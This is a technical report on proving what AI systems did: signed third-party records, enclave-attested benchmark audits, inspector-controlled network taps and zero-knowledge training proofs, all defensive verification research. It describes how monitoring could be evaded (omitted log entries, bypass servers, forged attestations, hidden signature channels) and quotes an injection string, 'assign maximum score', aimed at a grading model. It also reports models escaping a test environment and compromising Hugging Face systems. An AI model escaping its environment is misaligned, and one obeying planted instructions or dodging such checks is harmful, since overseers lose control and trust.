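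(The zkGPT proving times follow from the reported 767-fold speedup.) In a separate test on a run of a real coding assistant, proving took 99.74 seconds and verification 0.28 seconds. These are the developers' own measurements. FlashProve needs about 0.06 seconds per token for a far larger model, but it doesn't authenticate tool results. If zkAgent's proving time grew in proportion to length, a run of 100,000 tokens would take 11 hours to prove, even with a model as small as GPT-2.

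Binding tool results makes it harder to stage a harmless run for the audit, because the results must come from real services. A deployer could still open a second account with the same mail provider, have the agent do harmless work there, and prove the entire run. The public statement should therefore name the account, and the relying party needs independent reason to believe that the agent uses it for its real work.

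### Looking for the missing 40 actions

In the invented example, the deployer omits 40 violations from a log of 10,000 actions. Suppose 600 of the actions are payments through a bank, 1,400 are changes at a code host, and the other 8,000 stay within the deployer's own systems.

| Where the action happened | Actions | Violations left out | Entries in the deployer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 600 | 4 | 596 |
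| Code host | 1,400 | 6 | 1,394 |
| Deployer's own systems | 8,000 | 30 | 7,970 |

With complete records from the bank and the code host, the relying party would find ten actions missing from the log, which is enough to refute a claim that the log is complete. But no outsider has a record of the other 30 violations, so the relying party cannot tell from outside records that they exist.

The deployer may also withhold some of the bank's records. With a Web Proof, it could show 596 lines of the statement and hide four, or notarise the first page and never open the second. Every line it showed would be genuine. Grigor and colleagues' threat model assumes that the party running the agent may suppress results or pick the favourable ones, and their guarantees apply only to the results that party delivers.

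Relying parties can make this harder by fixing the query in advance. If the agreed check only looks up each entry of the deployer's log at the bank, it will miss the four payments that are missing from the log. The query should instead request all payments from a named account in March, and the deployer should have to show both the request and the whole reply. Otherwise the deployer could add a filter to the request that excludes the payments it wants to hide.

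Bank statements also have a built-in test for completeness. Suppose the account starts March with $50,000, receives nothing, and ends the month with $20,000. The payments must add up to $30,000, so if the 596 visible ones come to $29,100, payments worth $900 are missing. A code host could provide a similar test by including the total number of changes in its reply.

If the signed statement is complete, a zero-knowledge proof becomes much more informative. The deployer could prove that all 600 payments on the statement appear in its log and that each had a permission, without revealing whom it paid. The relying party would then have good evidence about that account, but the deployer could still have made payments from an account at another bank without the relying party knowing.

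The relying party could also get the statement directly from the bank, with the deployer's consent. It would then not need the notary or the deployer's selection, but it would see all the payments.

### From bank records to physical goods

A project led from Cambridge plans to use similar records to prove claims about physical goods. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, describes a collaboration between the University of Cambridge, the nonprofit SINE Foundation, Ink & Switch and the start-up Light Squares, initially funded by a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA had already argued in *Trust everything everywhere opportunity space* (2025) that tools such as encryption and signatures "do not extend to the physical world".

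CCTI plans to develop mechanisms "that bind data to its sources" and proofs that combine such data without disclosing confidential records. One example is a manufacturer's AI agent that is looking for a supplier and must judge claims from another company's agent about production, emissions and finances.

Kleppmann's main example is a company that claims to make low-carbon steel. A sample of the steel may reveal how it was made, but not the emissions from producing the hydrogen and electricity the company used. The company would therefore download its bank transactions and prove with TLSNotary, a zkTLS tool, that they are genuine. It would link each transaction to a digital invoice that carries product and emissions data. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the company bought a lot of renewable electricity and green hydrogen but no coke, the coal-based fuel for blast furnaces. The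 hydrogen supplier would provide its own proof, which the steelmaker's proof would incorporate.

The claim about coke is the hardest to support, because it requires a complete record. The proof would have to cover every account from which the company could have paid for coke, and even then a sister company might have paid instead. Kleppmann notes that the steelmaker would also have to prove it was not reselling high-emission steel from another producer. The bank can vouch for a payment's amount and recipient, but the description of the goods comes from the seller, who has an interest in the sale.

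Kleppmann also lists signed sensor readings, government websites, certificates from certification bodies, and emails with DKIM signatures as possible evidence. With DKIM, the sender's mail domain signs outgoing messages. This would be of little use for checking the emails that a deployer's agent sends, because the deployer's own domain would normally sign them. A customer's reply would be better evidence, since the customer's domain signs it.

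CCTI aims to verify claims "without trusted intermediaries", which seems too strong a description of this plan because TLSNotary depends on a notary and Kleppmann acknowledges that the relying party must trust the bank's certificate. A better argument for the plan is that it combines many sources. A steelmaker that lied about its hydrogen might need false records from its supplier that match the payments at the bank, and each additional participant makes the fraud harder to arrange.

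The project builds on a paper in which Kleppmann and a doctoral student showed how a data centre's operator could prove to each customer the carbon emissions from that customer's computing. To keep the problem manageable, they counted only emissions from electricity, not those from making the hardware. CCTI now plans to study when evidence is worth producing, and to use prototypes based on language models to measure how much cryptographic proofs help agents that do not trust each other reach agreement.

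## Running the audit inside trusted hardware

Much of what an AI system does involves no outside party, such as a bank, that could sign a record of it, so some designers rely on a signing key inside the processor. The processor uses this key to sign reports of which program is running in its trusted execution environment, or enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran AI safety benchmarks in enclaves so that outsiders can check which model, test code and test data produced a score.

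### What the processor signs

The report contains a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the machine has loaded at a given moment. Software loads in stages, and each stage measures the next one before starting it. The machine keeps a running value m and updates it for each new component:

m_new = H(m_old, H(component))

This is a hash chain whose entries are programs. Software can only add to the chain, so a modified operating system cannot restore the expected value by loading something else later.

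The processor signs the measurement together with a few bytes that the program inside the enclave supplies. Intel's TDX, an enclave technology for servers, allows 64 bytes, which is enough for a program that has just scored a model to include a hash of the score. The processor doesn't check these bytes. Its signature shows only that software with this measurement supplied them, so whether the score is correct depends on how that software works and what data it received.

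Somebody also has to vouch for the signing key and decide which measurements are acceptable. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, give names to these jobs. (People sometimes call RFC 9334 an internet standard, but the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document.)

| Role | Job | Who does it in the benchmark audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | The enclave |
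| Endorser | Vouches for the device and its key | Amazon, which makes the enclave hardware |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the acceptable measurements | Whoever publishes the enclave's software, which anyone can rebuild and hash |
| Verifier | Checks the report | The model's developer, the auditor or a user |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A regulator or a user |

In the passport model described by Birkholz and colleagues, the attester takes its report to a verifier and then shows the verifier's result to relying parties. Because one party may fill several roles, a deployer that ran its own verifier could approve its own report. In the background-check model, the relying party passes the report to a verifier that it trusts, which is safer when the deployer has an interest in the result.

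The relying party can prevent a deployer from reusing an old report by sending a random number that the new report must include. This shows only that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the report may be much older.

### An audit in three enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues consider a developer that will not share its model's weights and an auditor that shares its test only with the regulator. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The audit then runs as follows:

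1. An enclave starts from public software, creates a key pair and publishes a report that includes the public key. The developer checks the report and encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it. The enclave compresses the model by storing the weights less precisely, then publishes a report that links the hashes of the full and compressed versions. (This step is optional.)
2. A fresh enclave creates new keys. The developer sends it the compressed model and the auditor sends it the test, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, and publishes a report in a public log that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test.
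3. Another enclave serves users. It downloads the earlier reports and shuts down if the developer loads a model with the wrong hash. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply, along with a report that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

Running the audit inside trusted hardware addresses two weaknesses of the evaluation certificates discussed earlier. The developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them, and users get evidence of which model replied without anyone computing a zero-knowledge proof.

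Users still have to trust the regulator's judgement of the test, because they see only the test's hash. They may also receive replies from the full model with a score from the compressed one. Schnabl and colleagues describe the compressed model's audit as a valid approximation, but in their experiments the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and the full model scored 58.9%. The audit understated the full model's score in this case, but on a safety test it could overstate it, because the first report shows only that one model came from the other, not that both refuse the same requests.

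The published pseudocode also mistakenly leaves the audit result out of the second report. According to the text, that report covers the result, but the line that creates the report lists only the hashes of the model and the test. Anyone who implemented that line literally would get a genuine report that could be presented with any score.

A deployer may also be able to keep a failed audit out of the log by cutting the enclave's connection before the result gets there. The threat model doesn't cover this because it excludes attacks that block communication. The auditor would at least notice, since it has to upload the test for every run.

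### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. They sent 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with three other set-ups.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
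| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% on the same number of cores. But the price roughly doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine, part of which must stay available to the host.

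By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave would take 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, which the GPU could do in about eight minutes.

Most of this gap comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times, though they did not build one. They mention Nvidia's H100 as a candidate but note that, at the time, an enclave could not span several GPUs, so larger models would still need the compression step.

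### Data from outside and other machines

In a benchmark, the auditor supplies the questions and the enclave produces the answers. Monitoring is harder because most of the relevant events happen outside the enclave. If the deployer in the invented example ran its log check in an enclave, the enclave's report would reveal no more about the 40 omitted actions than the zero-knowledge proof did.

It also helps to run the agent's harness in the enclave. If the measured program both sends the agent's emails and writes the record, the deployer cannot make it skip 40 entries without changing the program and therefore its measurement. The enclave can also open its own encrypted connection to a bank, so the machine's owner cannot alter the bank's reply in transit and no separate notary is needed.

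The owner still controls everything around the enclave, and can restart the enclave or restore it to an earlier state. Birkholz and colleagues note that many enclaves have no clock of their own, so the owner could supply false dates for a record meant to cover March.

A measurement also describes software as it was when it loaded. AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, measures only what is present at launch, while Intel's TDX has extra registers for measuring components that load later. With either, an attacker who takes over an approved program through a bug may leave the measurement unchanged.

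Even a perfect report covers only one machine. As with Mnemom's gateway, the deployer could bypass the enclave, in this case by sending the 40 violations through an ordinary agent on a second server. The enclave's record would be authentic and complete for that enclave, but it would not include those violations.

Outside services could make this harder by refusing requests from machines without a valid report. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that deals only with systems it knows to be in a good state. If a mail gateway accepted messages only from software with an approved measurement, the ordinary agent could not send its 40 emails through it. Attestation would then support a claim that the record is complete, at least for those emails. Actions inside the deployer's own systems don't have to go through a gateway, so detecting them would take other means, such as an inspector's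 tap on the network.

### A secret key in the deployer's machine

An enclave's guarantee depends on a secret key inside a machine that the deployer may own. Anyone who obtained the key could sign a report with an approved measurement and a made-up result, without running the approved software. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because its soundness doesn't depend on which machine the prover uses.

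In 2025, researchers showed that physical access to a machine can be enough to defeat attestation on current server chips. The chip makers do not dispute this, but say their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel replied that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no integrity protection against attackers with physical access, so it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. It also pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer server processors that adds protection against some of the attacks.

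In October 2025, after researchers extended the earlier work to newer chips, Intel still considered physical attacks out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD also considers them out of scope for SEV-SNP and has announced no plans for mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

This position is reasonable for a company that rents a server and mainly wants protection from the cloud provider's software. But in monitoring, the party with the most reason to forge a report may keep the server in its own building.

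Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, but the attestation doesn't include this information. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard attestation report identifies the processor and the software but contains no evidence of where the machine is.

*TDXRay* (2026), a further notice that Intel published in April, responds to research on what a malicious cloud host can infer about data in an enclave. Intel says that software inside the enclave can prevent such inference if its programmers follow Intel's guidance. The research concerns secrecy rather than forged reports, but it matters for an audit that depends on keeping the test questions from the deployer.

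### Who holds the machine

There are several ways to reduce the risk from physical access, and a relying party can combine them.

| Remedy | What it adds | What stays on trust | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party holds the machine | The deployer cannot get at the hardware | The third party and its staff | Cloud providers already rent out enclaves |
| Proof of where the machine stands | The relying party can check who holds it | Whoever keeps the register or certifies the machine | A working check for Intel machines at Google; broader schemes are less mature |
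| Tamper-evident enclosure | Opening the machine leaves a trace or destroys the key | The enclosure's design and whoever inspects it | Common for small devices that store keys; largely a proposal for AI servers |
| Chips from several makers | A forger has to defeat each maker's attestation | That the chips do not fail together | Possible with current chips, but the benchmark audit used only one kind |

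Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on machines rented from Amazon, so a deployer using it would not have physical possession of the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can serve as a disinterested third party because it would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by physically attacking its own servers. This is plausible when the deployer is one of thousands of customers, but much less so when the deployer is the cloud provider, which is possible because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI models.

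For those companies, an auditor or regulator might need its own machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe an owner that runs its own endorser, which vouches only for the owner's devices. An auditor could similarly reject reports from any machine outside its premises, but the deployer would then have to agree to run its model on the auditor's premises.

#### Checking the location

Renting a cloud machine reassures a relying party only if the deployer can show that the report came from that machine. An Intel TDX report comes with a certificate that contains an identifier for the machine, and anyone can now look it up in Google's public register to check whether it belongs to Google. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains to customers how to do this.

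Flashbots, an organisation that uses enclaves for blockchain services, has built this lookup into its verification software, so users can now tell whether a report comes from a Google data centre or "potentially someone's basement". Flashbots would prefer Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, because any hosting company could adopt them. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* says Intel has announced the scheme.

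Rezabek and colleagues, some of whom work at Flashbots, propose a stricter method that adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine starts. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM. The processor and the TPM each record the start of the same virtual machine, and the verifier checks that the records match. This prevents a deployer from combining TPM evidence from a cloud machine with a processor report from a machine at home.

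The protocol has been prototyped on Intel machines at Google and proven to bind a workload to its location, under assumptions that include an honest data centre. It does not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP chips, because the comparison needs measurements of software loaded later, which SEV-SNP does not provide.

Other groups are working on registers that don't depend on one cloud company. zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud alliance, says that the alliance maintains a public register linking chips to the facilities that house them, and that several members check and sign each entry. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes this as a witness-based approach. A relying party then trusts the members' visits, but somebody could move a server after a visit.

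*V-PEA* (Krishnan, 2026) proposes a common format for evidence of both a machine's software and its physical location. It is an Internet-Draft from June 2026, so it may change or lapse.

#### Seals and second chips

Physical protection in Birkholz and colleagues' examples ranges from a Bluetooth speaker's sturdy case, which may be its only real isolation, to specialised hardware that resists attempts to open the chip or tamper with its power supply. Banks already use small devices that erase their keys when someone opens them. An AI server is harder to seal because it needs a lot of cooling and regular repairs.

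If an enclosure can only show signs of tampering, someone independent has to inspect it. A deployer that opened the machine the day after an inspection could produce false reports until the next one. The relying party would have to doubt every report since the last clean inspection, so frequent inspections limit how many reports are in doubt.

Using chips from several makers requires no inspections. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step of the audit on different enclave technologies, so that every party can choose which one to trust. A cautious relying party would accept a result only if all of them agree. Suppose each maker's enclave has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. With two makers, the chance that a forger can defeat both is

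0.05² = 0.25%

But each enclave holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, so a single broken one can leak them. The chance of that rises from 5% to

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The independence assumption is also weak if the deployer keeps both machines in the same room, because it then has physical access to both, and neither Intel nor AMD promises protection against that. Using hardware from a second maker protects better against a flaw in one company's software or the theft of its keys than against physical access.

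The comparison would also need some tolerance, because the same compressed model's accuracy varied from 48.6% to 52.6% across runs in the prototype's tests. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this variation to random sampling.

### Scoring grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes an enclave for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications, while a human panel makes the final decisions. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them. A rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the declared model and rules on the application as submitted.

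Software outside the enclave hashes the original file and extracts its visible text. It screens the text for hidden instructions to the model, such as "assign maximum score", and hashes the cleaned version. The model then scores the cleaned version inside the enclave. The enclave signs a bundle containing both hashes, the measurement of the model and rules, a timestamp from an outside authority, and the score report. An auditor compares the measurement with a public list of approved versions.

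Bicakci chooses hardware because zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters would be too expensive. FlashProve has since weakened that argument. Schnabl and colleagues' CPU enclave cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens. At the rental price assumed earlier, batched proofs for as many tokens from a much larger model would cost less than a dollar.

Better reasons to use an enclave here are that a grant application is usually too long for FlashProve and that anyone checking the proof would see the prompt, which includes the secret scoring rules. An enclave can keep the prompt private and run the ordinary version of the model.

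The agency also has little to gain from physically attacking its own server. An employee changing a score afterwards or someone loading last year's rules by mistake is more likely, and the bundle exposes both. If a company owned the machine and its main product's approval depended on one short verdict, a zero-knowledge proof would be better.

With either technology, the agency could still alter the application before it reaches the model. For example, its cleaning software might drop a page. An auditor with the original file can repeat the cleaning and compare hashes, if the software always gives the same output for the same file. The applicant should keep a copy of the original, or the auditor will have to get that from the agency as well.

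The bundle also does not show how many times the agency ran the model. If the model uses random sampling, the agency could rerun it and keep the score it prefers, as a deployer could with a monitor's verdict. Deriving the random numbers from the application's hash would largely prevent this.

Bicakci acknowledges that attestation does not prove a model is unbiased, since a biased model produces valid bundles as long as it is the approved model. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved versions, because it could approve a version that nobody else had examined, and every bundle from that version would pass. Bicakci would therefore prefer an independent body to keep the list.

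### What vendors put into an attestation

Vendors have begun to offer attestations of a program's behavior as well as its identity. On 25 August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), which sells software for running AI on confidential data, announced an open record format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence). It combines existing standards, including the architecture in RFC 9334, and adds fields for an agent's policies, data and tools. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the founding collaborators, and the Linux Foundation will govern the format.

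A processor can measure the software that writes such a record, but the other fields depend on what that software does.

| Field | What a valid attestation can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The machine loaded this software | Whether the software has bugs |
| Policies | The software recorded that these policies applied | Whether it enforced them correctly, and whether they were strict enough |
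| Data classification | The software recorded this label | Whether someone labelled the data correctly |
| Tools | The software recorded these calls | Whether the agent had another way to act, and what each service did in response |

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says companies can use the format to prove what their AI models and agents "actually did". That claim is too strong unless every action has to pass through the measured software. An AMD representative says TRACE gives evidence of "not just where their AI ran, but how it behaved", but an ordinary SEV-SNP report contains no location, and the announcement doesn't specify who must hold the machine.

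OPAQUE also reports more than 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library many times, so the download count is weak evidence that companies rely on the records.

OPAQUE justifies the format by citing OpenAI's disclosure that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A TRACE record might have shown which restrictions were active in the test environment and which tools the models called there. It would not have covered what they did on Hugging Face's machines, so investigators would also need Hugging Face's own logs.

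## Instruments that the inspecting side controls

An enclave's signing key may sit in a machine that the deployer can physically attack. The inspecting side can avoid this by installing its own instrument on the deployer's premises and keeping control of it. Arms-control engineers worked on this arrangement long before anyone wanted to monitor AI, because states had to decide whether to let rivals put sensors on their territory.

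### Seismic sensors on the other side's territory

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground like a small earthquake, but distant seismic stations can miss small tests. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, examined how much stations inside the monitored country would help. The office added that any such network must also defeat credible attempts to evade or deceive it.

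The host, meaning the state under inspection, could replace the station's outgoing data with a recording from a quiet day. The inspector could hide a listening device in the station and transmit more than ground-movement data. Encryption would make the data harder to replace, but the host could no longer read what the station was sending out of its territory.

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, summed up nearly two decades of development and concluded that one system can satisfy both sides. It relies on authentication without secrecy, in which the sensor's messages stay readable but nobody can alter them unnoticed. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, quote the two conditions from Simmons's earlier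 work:

- The receiver recognises a genuine message by redundant information that it expects to find there.
- The host decrypts the message and confirms that it contains exactly what the host expected.

The type of key determines when the host can check the sensor's messages. If the sensor and inspector share a secret key, the host could use it to forge readings, so it can receive the key only after the message has gone out. With public-key signatures, the host can check every message before letting it through, because the public key cannot produce signatures. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), Draelos recommended public keys for the test ban, where many countries use the data.

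The sensor stands on the host's land, but the host must not obtain the private key it signs with. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) says a modern sensor should sign all data at the source, add a counter that rises with every message, and sit in an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering. The counter exposes missing messages because the host cannot renumber the rest without the key.

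Pierson and Robertson call systems that depend on a secret key brittle, because they fail completely once an adversary extracts the key. Physical attacks exposed the same weakness in enclaves. The seal makes extracting the key harder but not impossible.

An inspector that held the only key could forge a reading of an explosion and accuse the host. Simmons therefore combined two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. If a reading must carry valid codes from both the host's device and the inspector's, neither side can forge one alone, and an outside arbiter can rely on it.

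### Hidden messages in a valid signature

The host can read every message and still miss a leak. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so a single message has many valid signatures. A dishonest device could try about a thousand of them and send one whose last ten bits encode secret information. The host would see a correct reading with a valid signature.

According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons discovered a hidden channel in a scheme for verifying missiles that a country would move around as in a shell game. The scheme was never used, though Simmons attributed this to its cost. One defence against such channels is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

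Sandia developed working instruments for seismic data. *Seismic Data Authenticator* (1997), a mailing-list post, describes a 185-page Sandia report on the third-generation authenticator and claims that the report cites deficient algorithms supplied by the US National Security Agency. If so, the inspector was at greater risk than the host, because a host that could break the algorithm could forge readings that showed no seismic event. In *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system*, Hart and Rembold report a later test at Sandia of a borehole recorder with its signing card active.

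None of this guarantees that a sensor is close enough to the event. Simmons assumed a working data acquisition system and dealt only with manipulation of its data. The *Science* article *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban* concluded that even extensive seismic networks inside a country cannot ensure that every underground explosion is identified. AI computing is harder still to observe, because an AI model's traffic stays in its cable and the inspector has to find the right one, whereas the ground carries the signal of a test to any sensor near enough.

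### Taps on a data centre's network

Cankaya applies the same principles to AI in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The draft concerns an agreement between rival states, such as the US and China, that might require them to run only approved models and not to use them for covert influence campaigns. In Cankaya's worst case, the deployer is a government working with all its companies, and the inspector is another government working with all of its own, which wants to steal the deployer's models.

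The deployer groups its AI chips into pods of a few hundred, and everything that enters or leaves a pod must pass through a monitored cable. The system then works as follows:

1. A network tap copies the traffic. A fixed circuit hashes groups of data packets without interpreting them, and only the hashes leave the building.
2. An optical splitter gives the deployer the same hashes. The deployer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, which shows whether the tap sent anything else.
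3. The deployer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that explains which hashes belong to which request, reply or file.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The deployer must deliver the matching traffic to an isolated room on its own site.
5. Three small computer clusters in that room check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model and screen the result for forbidden uses. The deployer trusts one cluster, the inspector another, and a third party the last.
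6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides.

The hashes are commitments, but here the inspector's device makes them while the work is running. If the deployer later decides to hide a request, it is too late, because the inspector already holds the hash.

| Safeguard | What it rules out | Who relies on which device |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing at the tap | Later changes to traffic that crossed the tap | The inspector relies on the tap |
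| Recomputing the hashes | A tap that sends secrets in place of hashes | The deployer relies on its own computer |
| Sending the hashes on through a converter | Hidden signals in the light or its timing | The deployer relies on its converter; the inspector checks the converter's output |
| Random challenges | A deployer that chooses which records to show | The inspector relies on its own random choice |
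| Rerunning the model | A false account of what produced a reply | Each party relies on its own cluster |
| Comparing verdicts | One compromised cluster that approves a false record or leaks data | Each party relies on its own cluster |

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and the only parts both must trust are optical and mechanical, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. Chips are much harder to inspect. Cankaya cites research in which a hidden flaw came from altered impurities in the silicon, without any added circuits.

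Cankaya tries to limit the hidden channels that worried Simmons. The taps do not send timestamps, because the last digits could carry a message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The taps also sign their hashes, and these signatures would need the same protection as a seismic sensor's. A deliberate malfunction can also reveal one bit, so the two sides must agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

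### Rerunning the sampled work

None of the 192 ordinary replies in the FlashProve tests matched the integer model exactly. Cankaya avoids this mismatch by repeating the original floating-point computation, including its rounding. The deployer has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the model processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with software that emulates the original rounding.

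Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that perhaps nobody fully trusts. In Cankaya's arrangement, a simple trusted device sends the inputs to such a chip but withholds the output that the deployer claimed, so a compromised chip can't just repeat it.

The clusters need an air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network, because they handle the deployer's weights and its customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room could be as small as three server racks, which makes it practical to guard strictly. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, is a precedent. It analyses sensitive detector data and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

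A successful rerun shows which model produced a reply, but not whether the use was forbidden. Cankaya suggests that language models could judge that inside the isolated room. The models could misjudge a case or follow an instruction, hidden in the traffic, to report nothing. Because the deployer keeps the records, the inspector can re-examine old traffic with better software, and a cheater has to guess what that software will detect.

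### What 3,000 checks can find

If one record in a thousand is false, the earlier spot-check formula gives 3,000 random checks about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The chance is 26% with 300 checks and 99.995% with 10,000. This assumes that every check of a false record exposes it.

In a large data centre, even a tiny share of requests is a large number. In Cankaya's reference case, 200,000 AI chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, so one in a thousand would be 17 million. If the deployer misused only 1,000 requests a day, 3,000 daily checks would have about a 0.02% chance of finding one on any given day, or about 6% over a year.

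Random sampling is therefore good evidence against cheating that takes up a noticeable share of the machines, such as a large hidden training run. It is much weaker evidence against a few dangerous requests, and Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose to be the hardest violation to detect.

Cankaya's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which would remove the need for the isolated room. Cankaya estimates the computing time from zkLLM, an earlier proof system that took 803 seconds per proof on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would occupy 28 GPUs for a day. Proving in batches with FlashProve would take less than eight hours on one GPU for requests of up to 1,024 tokens, but only if the deployer served the integer version of the model.

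### Hidden work on monitored machines

A deployer could try to run secret work inside a monitored pod and move the results out by another route. The taps would not detect this. Cankaya proposes three further defences.

One defence is to limit the other routes by which signals can leave, such as radio waves, sound and power lines. The inspector would use enclosures, filters and jamming to keep any hidden channel below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about a century. But a 750-word reply would take about half a minute, so this defence does little against small amounts of text.

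Another option is a memory test, in which the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces of it from unpredictable positions. If the deployer has kept space free for a hidden program, some of the data must be stored elsewhere, and fetching it takes longer. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while reading another server's memory takes one to two microseconds. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its built-in drives would take hours.

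The inspector can also compare the declared work with what the machines could have done. If a pod can produce a million tokens a minute and its records show only 600,000, the deployer has to account for the unused capacity. The deployer may have had few customers, and memory tests during the quiet periods could help check that.

### Proofs of training with network observations

Taps at the edge of a pod are not enough to monitor training, because a large run spreads across many pods. Monitoring it would require a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the cluster's much faster internal links. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes tapping the internal links. The trainer, who is the deployer here, proves that it followed a committed training procedure, and the taps supply evidence that the training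 took place.

Without the taps, the trainer could make up a consistent record of a training run that never happened, just as a deployer can invent a log.

Before training starts, the trainer commits to the data, the initial weights w₀ and a private description of the procedure:

commitment = H(H(procedure) ∥ root(data) ∥ root(w₀))

Here root is a Merkle root, and ∥ joins the values. An auditor then picks random examples from the committed data, and the trainer proves that it ran the first training step on them correctly. During the run, the GPUs hash intermediate results from each layer of the model, and the taps hash the messages between servers.

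After the auditor signs the finished chain of hashes, a random seed determines which steps and values to check. The auditor committed to this seed before training, so neither side can steer the selection. The trainer reruns the selected steps and proves in a zkVM that the results match both its own hashes and those from the taps.

With 4,605 values sampled from one table of results, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the table is about 1 in 10^20. The guarantee for a whole training run is weaker. If the trainer altered 1% of the steps, a sample of 1,000 steps would miss all the altered ones about 4 times in 100,000. If the trainer altered only one of 100,000 steps, the same size sample would find that step about 1% of the time.

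Some claims are easier to check, such as a trainer's claim that a training run used less computing than a legal threshold. Extra training steps would produce extra messages, which the auditor can count at the taps. A model larger than declared would not fit the committed weights. If the trainer used ten times the declared data, two random checks would detect it 99% of the time. Detecting 10% extra data with the same probability would take 49 checks.

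### The objections to dedicated hardware

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this approach over new chips with built-in verification for two reasons. First, such chips belong to a handful of companies, and rival states are unlikely to base an agreement on one firm's supply chain. Open designs would reduce this dependence, but states would first have to agree on a design. Second, designing, certifying and installing the chips would take six to ten years, whereas the team expects a deployable proof of concept of its own system in about 36 months.

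These objections also apply to parts of their own proposal. The early version of the network observer is a commercial network card that attests to its own software, so the auditor would have to trust the card's maker. The stronger version uses the auditor's own tap, but an open and formally verified tap that can hash 400 billion bits per second does not exist yet. Neither version captures traffic between GPUs in the same server, and the remedy they discuss is trusted execution inside the GPU.

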